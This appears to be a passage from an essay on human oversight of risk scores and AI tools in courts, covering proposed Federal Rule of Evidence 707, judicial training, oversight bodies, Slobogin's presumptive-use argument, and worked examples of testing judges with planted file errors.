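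The draft has since stalled. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee received mixed comments and revised the text in May 2026. It decided not to hold a second round of consultation yet because it wanted technology experts to examine the rule at its fall meeting first. In June the committee above it also sent the rule back for study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

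Rule 707 would not have helped a bail judge directly, because the federal evidence rules don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing. It also would not have required judges to be trained or tested. But the committee's draft note lists questions that would suit any court tool, such as whether the training data represents the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access. A judge can ask these questions without knowing how a neural network works, but may need some help judging the answers.

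### Individual judges and oversight bodies

Training individual judges is the proposal closest to current practice. According to an article published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, technologists too often treat any human check as sufficient and ignore the reviewer's quality and experience. The article raises this concern especially about AI that drafts judicial opinions, where the reviewer needs enough legal expertise to notice errors in a fluent draft.

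That is a good reason to choose experienced reviewers, but it doesn't show that a course can produce them. The doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors, and most of the trained judges in the mid-Atlantic city made the tool's decisions worse.

If training is compulsory, someone also has to decide whether a judge has failed. If court administrators or a ministry could take cases away from judges who scored badly, judges might start to follow the tool to protect their positions. That would damage the independence that makes them useful as overseers. Judges could run the course and the test themselves and keep individual results private, but then the public would have to trust the profession to act on poor results.

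Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to overseeing high-risk AI systems, and finds the task too big for individual judges to do alone, however well they prepare. A "judge in the loop" reviews each output of a system and decides whether to override, disregard or defer to it. Courts in the EU may be tempted to name these judges as the competent overseers that the AI Act requires, since they already use the system and have authority over the case. Banks proposes a different role for judges in oversight, which she argues would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

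A judge can reject a risk score's recommendation for the shoplifter, but will never see enough cases to discover that the violence flag predicts poorly, and could not remove the flag anyway. Judges can also oversee AI outside individual cases by deciding which tools reach their colleagues, as they do in England's steering group. This work would add to case-by-case checks but could not replace them, because somebody still has to check each file.

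*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) goes further. It argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, who may lack full control over the systems they use, and that courts need dedicated oversight bodies. These bodies would combine human decisions about how a system is built with human review of its output. The article also discusses Ben Green's objection that human oversight can legitimise careless adoption of AI.

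A dedicated body could collect data that no single judge has and order corrections that apply to every later case. For the PSA, it might set one definition of a violent charge for every county. It would need statisticians, access to court records and the power to suspend a tool. A small county could hardly afford this for a single scoring tool, so several counties or a state would have to share the body.

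If the body belongs to the executive, the independence problem returns in another form, because officials who choose the cut-offs could steer decisions that the law gives to judges. Vendors might also gain influence over the body. If only the vendor understands a tool, the body may have to hire the vendor's former staff or rely on the vendor's own tests. A court can reduce this risk by requiring access for outside evaluators in the purchase contract.

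Adding overseers can also make each of them less careful. Suppose that a judge working alone catches 70% of the errors in the files. The court adds a reviewer, and both now relax because the other is there, so that each catches only 45%. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that at least one of them catches is

1 − 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.70,

so the court has paid for a second person and gained nothing. (The percentages are invented.) In practice the result could be worse, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is probably hard for the other too. EU law nonetheless requires a double check in one setting. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

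Courts can limit this problem by giving each overseer a different job. A pretrial officer could confirm the nine PSA entries and sign for them, the judge could look for important facts outside the score, and the oversight body could be responsible for the points and the grid. When something goes wrong, it would be clear whose check failed. This wouldn't help with errors that no one is assigned to catch, such as an officer's reasonable but unusual reading of a question about employment.

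### Experts and advisers

A judge who lacks technical knowledge can rely on an expert's. The revised draft of Rule 707 would ordinarily require a party offering AI evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Some commentators wanted to require an expert every time, while others argued that unbiased validation tests should be enough.

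The committee's draft note deals with opaque systems in a similar way. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But the party offering it could still get it admitted if an expert described how the developers trained the system and showed, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. This treats a measured error rate as a partial substitute for an explanation, which seems right because explanations of complex models often mislead readers.

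The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would avoid much of this by treating AI output as hearsay when a witness repeats it in court. His abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Judges already know the hearsay rules, so they would need less new training. Furman's committee thought these rules were a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin replies that the rules are well suited to separating AI evidence that courts should admit from evidence they should exclude.

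Neither approach fits a bail score well. The court's own pretrial staff report the score, so no party has a duty to prove that it is reliable. The court would have to appoint an expert itself, as Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already allows in proceedings where those rules apply.

Courts cannot afford an expert at every five-minute hearing, but they could hire one for each tool. The expert could examine the points the tool assigns and the local validation data, then write two pages for every judge to read, explaining, for example, that the violence flag is weak or which entries most often change a recommendation. The expert would still miss errors in individual files, such as a hearing entered twice.

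Relying on an expert also requires the judge to assess the expert's competence, and a judge who can't assess a risk score may be no better at assessing a statistician. A private adviser is harder to challenge than a witness whom both sides can question, though publishing the adviser's notes would at least let defence lawyers dispute them. The court should also ask who pays the adviser, because the people who know a proprietary tool best may work for the company that makes it.

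### Letting the score decide

The proposals so far are meant to improve the human check, but in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023), the law professor Christopher Slobogin argues that courts should mostly do without it. He wants the result of a well-validated instrument to dictate the decision unless there is unusually strong evidence against it, so that courts normally detain only people whom the tool rates as high risk. A judge could depart from the result because a defendant "has threatened to kill his wife if released", or because a defendant who missed two hearings now has a job and a car.

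Slobogin argues that a tool will probably outperform most judges if officials develop it on local data and re-evaluate it regularly. The tool must also be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match the actual rates, and rank defendants well, as measured by the AUC. In Cook County, the PSA rated only 7% of arrestees as high risk for missing court and 8% as high risk for a violent crime, so detaining only high-risk people would free many defendants who now wait in jail.

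He thinks judges would not do this on their own, because most are elected, many trust their own instincts, and they face no consequences for ignoring a score. He cites a temporary rise in releases in Kentucky, which he credits to the PSA, but the state adopted that tool only after the rise. An early study of 2,298 arrestees in San Francisco supports his view more directly.

| Group | PSA recommended detention | Probation department recommended detention | Judges detained |
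|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |

At each step, people added detentions, and they added more for Hispanic and Black arrestees than for white arrestees. The judges may have had private information that justified some of these decisions, and the table doesn't show who would have offended. But it is hard to see why such information would have favoured detention so strongly in every group.

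Slobogin also answers the complaint that a score ignores the individual. He points out that a defendant's story can help or hurt, since a judge may hear about a difficult childhood and conclude that the person is dangerous. Judges rarely write down their reasons in bail cases, whereas anyone can read the PSA's factors and dispute them. He responds to the charge of racial bias by noting that the tool's criminal history factors use convictions, which depend less on policing than arrests do. This is only partly right, because a pending charge can add as many as three points without a conviction.

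The evidence on judges' override skill mostly supports Slobogin's position. The main exception is the Wisconsin trial, where following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. Slobogin's precondition of local validation might not prevent this, since a county can have an accurate score and still set the cut-off for bail in the wrong place.

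Slobogin's argument is also much stronger for release than for detention. He suggests that prolonged detention should require close to the certainty police need for an arrest, which judges often put at 40–50%. Even the highest PSA score for a new arrest hardly meets that standard, since only about 40% of people with that score in New Mexico, and 32% in Multnomah County, had a new arrest, charge or jail booking. A court could therefore adopt half the proposal by making a low score binding in all but exceptional cases and treating a high score only as a reason to look more closely.

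Someone still has to check the entries. If the recommendation becomes nearly automatic, a hearing that a clerk enters twice will affect the decision unless an officer or a defence lawyer catches the error. The examples of the threat and the new job also assume that someone tells the judge about them, which was unlikely under Utah's paper procedure. Slobogin's plan would give judges a narrower task that is easier to teach, but it would require more of the people who prepare the file. It also depends on a tool whose factors everyone can read, so the argument doesn't apply to a random forest or a language model.

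### What a certificate would measure

A court will want some assurance that whoever checks algorithmic recommendations can do it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) described a range of options for the EU's AI Act, from checklists to experiments.

An auditor using a checklist would confirm, for example, that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is cheap and quick. But a judge could meet every item by attending a course, even while paying as little attention as the Pennsylvania judge who left an online training session running during an interview. More detailed items, such as a maximum shift length, would help a little, though Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding items indefinitely.

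An empirical test would have overseers monitor a system for a set time, and would measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This measures the ability the court cares about. But it requires people who know how to run such studies, the results may not transfer to other settings, and someone has to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist and also running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer.

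They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always describe its existing practice as the best possible. They name two drafts in preparation, a "Trustworthiness Framework" from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the international ISO/IEC CD 42105. A court reading such a standard should check whether it measures detected errors or only documents and training hours. The court should be equally careful with professional credentials for AI auditors, because auditing a system over thousands of cases and finding a mistake in one file take different skills.

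The Parliament Magazine opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory tests while the Act was still a proposal. It cited the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its human operator to stop paying attention. A checklist would have shown that an operator was in the car, but not that the operator was inattentive.

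### A test with planted errors

A court could build a test from closed case files. Staff would copy 200 of them, plant an error in 50, and confirm that the other 150 contain no errors. The planted errors should range from easy to spot, like a hearing entered twice, to hard, like a non-violent charge that a clerk has classed as violent, or a threat in the officer's statement that makes a lenient recommendation unsafe. Judges would have the same time, screen and records as in real work, and would mark each file as sound or doubtful.

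The test has to score false alarms as well as catches, because anyone can catch every error by doubting every file. Suppose two judges take it, and that 10% of the court's real files contain an error. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Clean files doubted | 60 of 150 (40%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| Errors caught per 1,000 real files | 90 | 70 |
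| Clean files doubted per 1,000 real files | 360 | 36 |

Judge A would find 20 more errors in 1,000 files than Judge B, but would also question 324 more files without errors. If a doubt leads to a five-minute call to a clerk, the extra calls take 27 hours, or about 80 minutes for each additional error found. That time could be well spent if an error means a needless week in jail. If a doubt leads straight to an override, Judge B is a much better overseer. The pass mark therefore has to depend on what happens after a judge raises a doubt.

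Short tests give imprecise results. If a judge catches a share p of n planted errors, the approximate 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so Judge B's true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%. With 200 planted errors, the margin falls to about 6 points.

Suppose a court certifies only judges who catch at least 60% of the planted errors in a test. With 50 planted errors, a judge whose true catch rate is 50% would still pass about one time in ten, and one whose true rate is 70% would fail about one time in twenty. With 200 planted errors, both mistakes become very rare. But keeping the same proportion of planted errors would take 800 files, which at ten minutes each would take every judge 133 hours, or more than three working weeks.

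A court could instead test its judges as a group. If 20 judges each reviewed 40 files, ten of which contained a planted error, each judge would spend less than seven hours on the test. The 200 planted errors would be enough to estimate the court's overall catch rate to within about 6 points. No judge would receive a grade, which removes most of the threat to independence. The court could not identify its weakest judge, but it would learn which kinds of error its judges miss and could change the report or the training accordingly.

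Judges would also know they were taking a test, and with errors in a quarter of the files they would probably be more alert than usual. Hiding test files in the daily workload would give a more realistic result. This would be possible with paper files like Utah's, but not in Dane County's hearings. The court would have to make sure that every test file was fictional and that no order issued in a test could reach a jail.

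Even a perfect score would certify an overseer for only part of the job, because nobody can plant a wrong forecast in a file or write an answer key for how much risk is acceptable. Langer and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy at the same time.

For a language model that summarises cases, staff could delete a fact, change a date or insert an invented citation. The certificate would expire sooner than one for the PSA, because the PSA's points can stay the same for years, while a company may update its language model every few months and change the kinds of mistake it makes. A judge trained to spot invented citations might be badly prepared for a model that cites real cases but leaves out inconvenient ones.

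### How many people checking takes

Even a skilled overseer needs enough time to check each case. Suppose a court handles 60 bail cases a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, including a look at the court records and sometimes a phone call. The checks would take ten hours a day, on top of the hearings. If one person can check files attentively for six hours a day, the court needs two overseers.

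The court could save time by having software flag the riskiest files. These might be files where changing a single entry would change the recommendation, or where part of the record comes from another county. Suppose that six of the 60 files contain an error that matters, and that the software flags 15 files, including four of those six. Suppose also that a ten-minute check catches 70% of errors and a six-minute check catches 45%. The table uses these invented figures.

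| Arrangement | Files checked | Time per day | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, ten minutes each | 60 | 10 hours | 4.2 |
| Every file, six minutes each | 60 | 6 hours | 2.7 |
| 15 flagged files and 5 others at random | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3.0 |
| 20 files at random | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.4 |

Checking the flagged files and a small sample catches about 70% as many errors as checking every file thoroughly, in a third of the time. It also does slightly better than a hurried check of every file. But if the flags were no better than chance, this arrangement would catch only 1.4 errors a day, the same as a random sample.

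The checker would find only about one error a week in the five random files read each day, but these files show what the flags miss. Without them, a court could believe for years that its flags were working when they were not. Over 250 working days the checker would read 1,250 unflagged files and find errors in about 3% of them, with a margin of about one percentage point. Since the checker catches only 70% of errors, the true rate would be a little over 4%.

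Under this arrangement, nobody would check the files of 40 of the 60 defendants in detail, which is hard to defend if one of them goes to jail because of a clerk's mistake. The court could require someone to check each defendant's file before the defendant is detained. It should also tell judges which files nobody has checked, because they may otherwise assume that an unflagged record is correct.

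The court should write the flagging rule itself or have an independent expert do it. A vendor benefits from a rule that flags few files, because each flag points to a possible fault in its product and makes the product more expensive to use.

Overseers could need much more time per case to check AI that summarises documents. Suppose a summary makes 20 factual claims, each with a page reference, and a clerk needs a minute to check each one. Checking 60 summaries a day would take 20 hours. The clerk would still miss anything the summaries left out, because finding omissions requires reading the files, which the court bought the tool to avoid.
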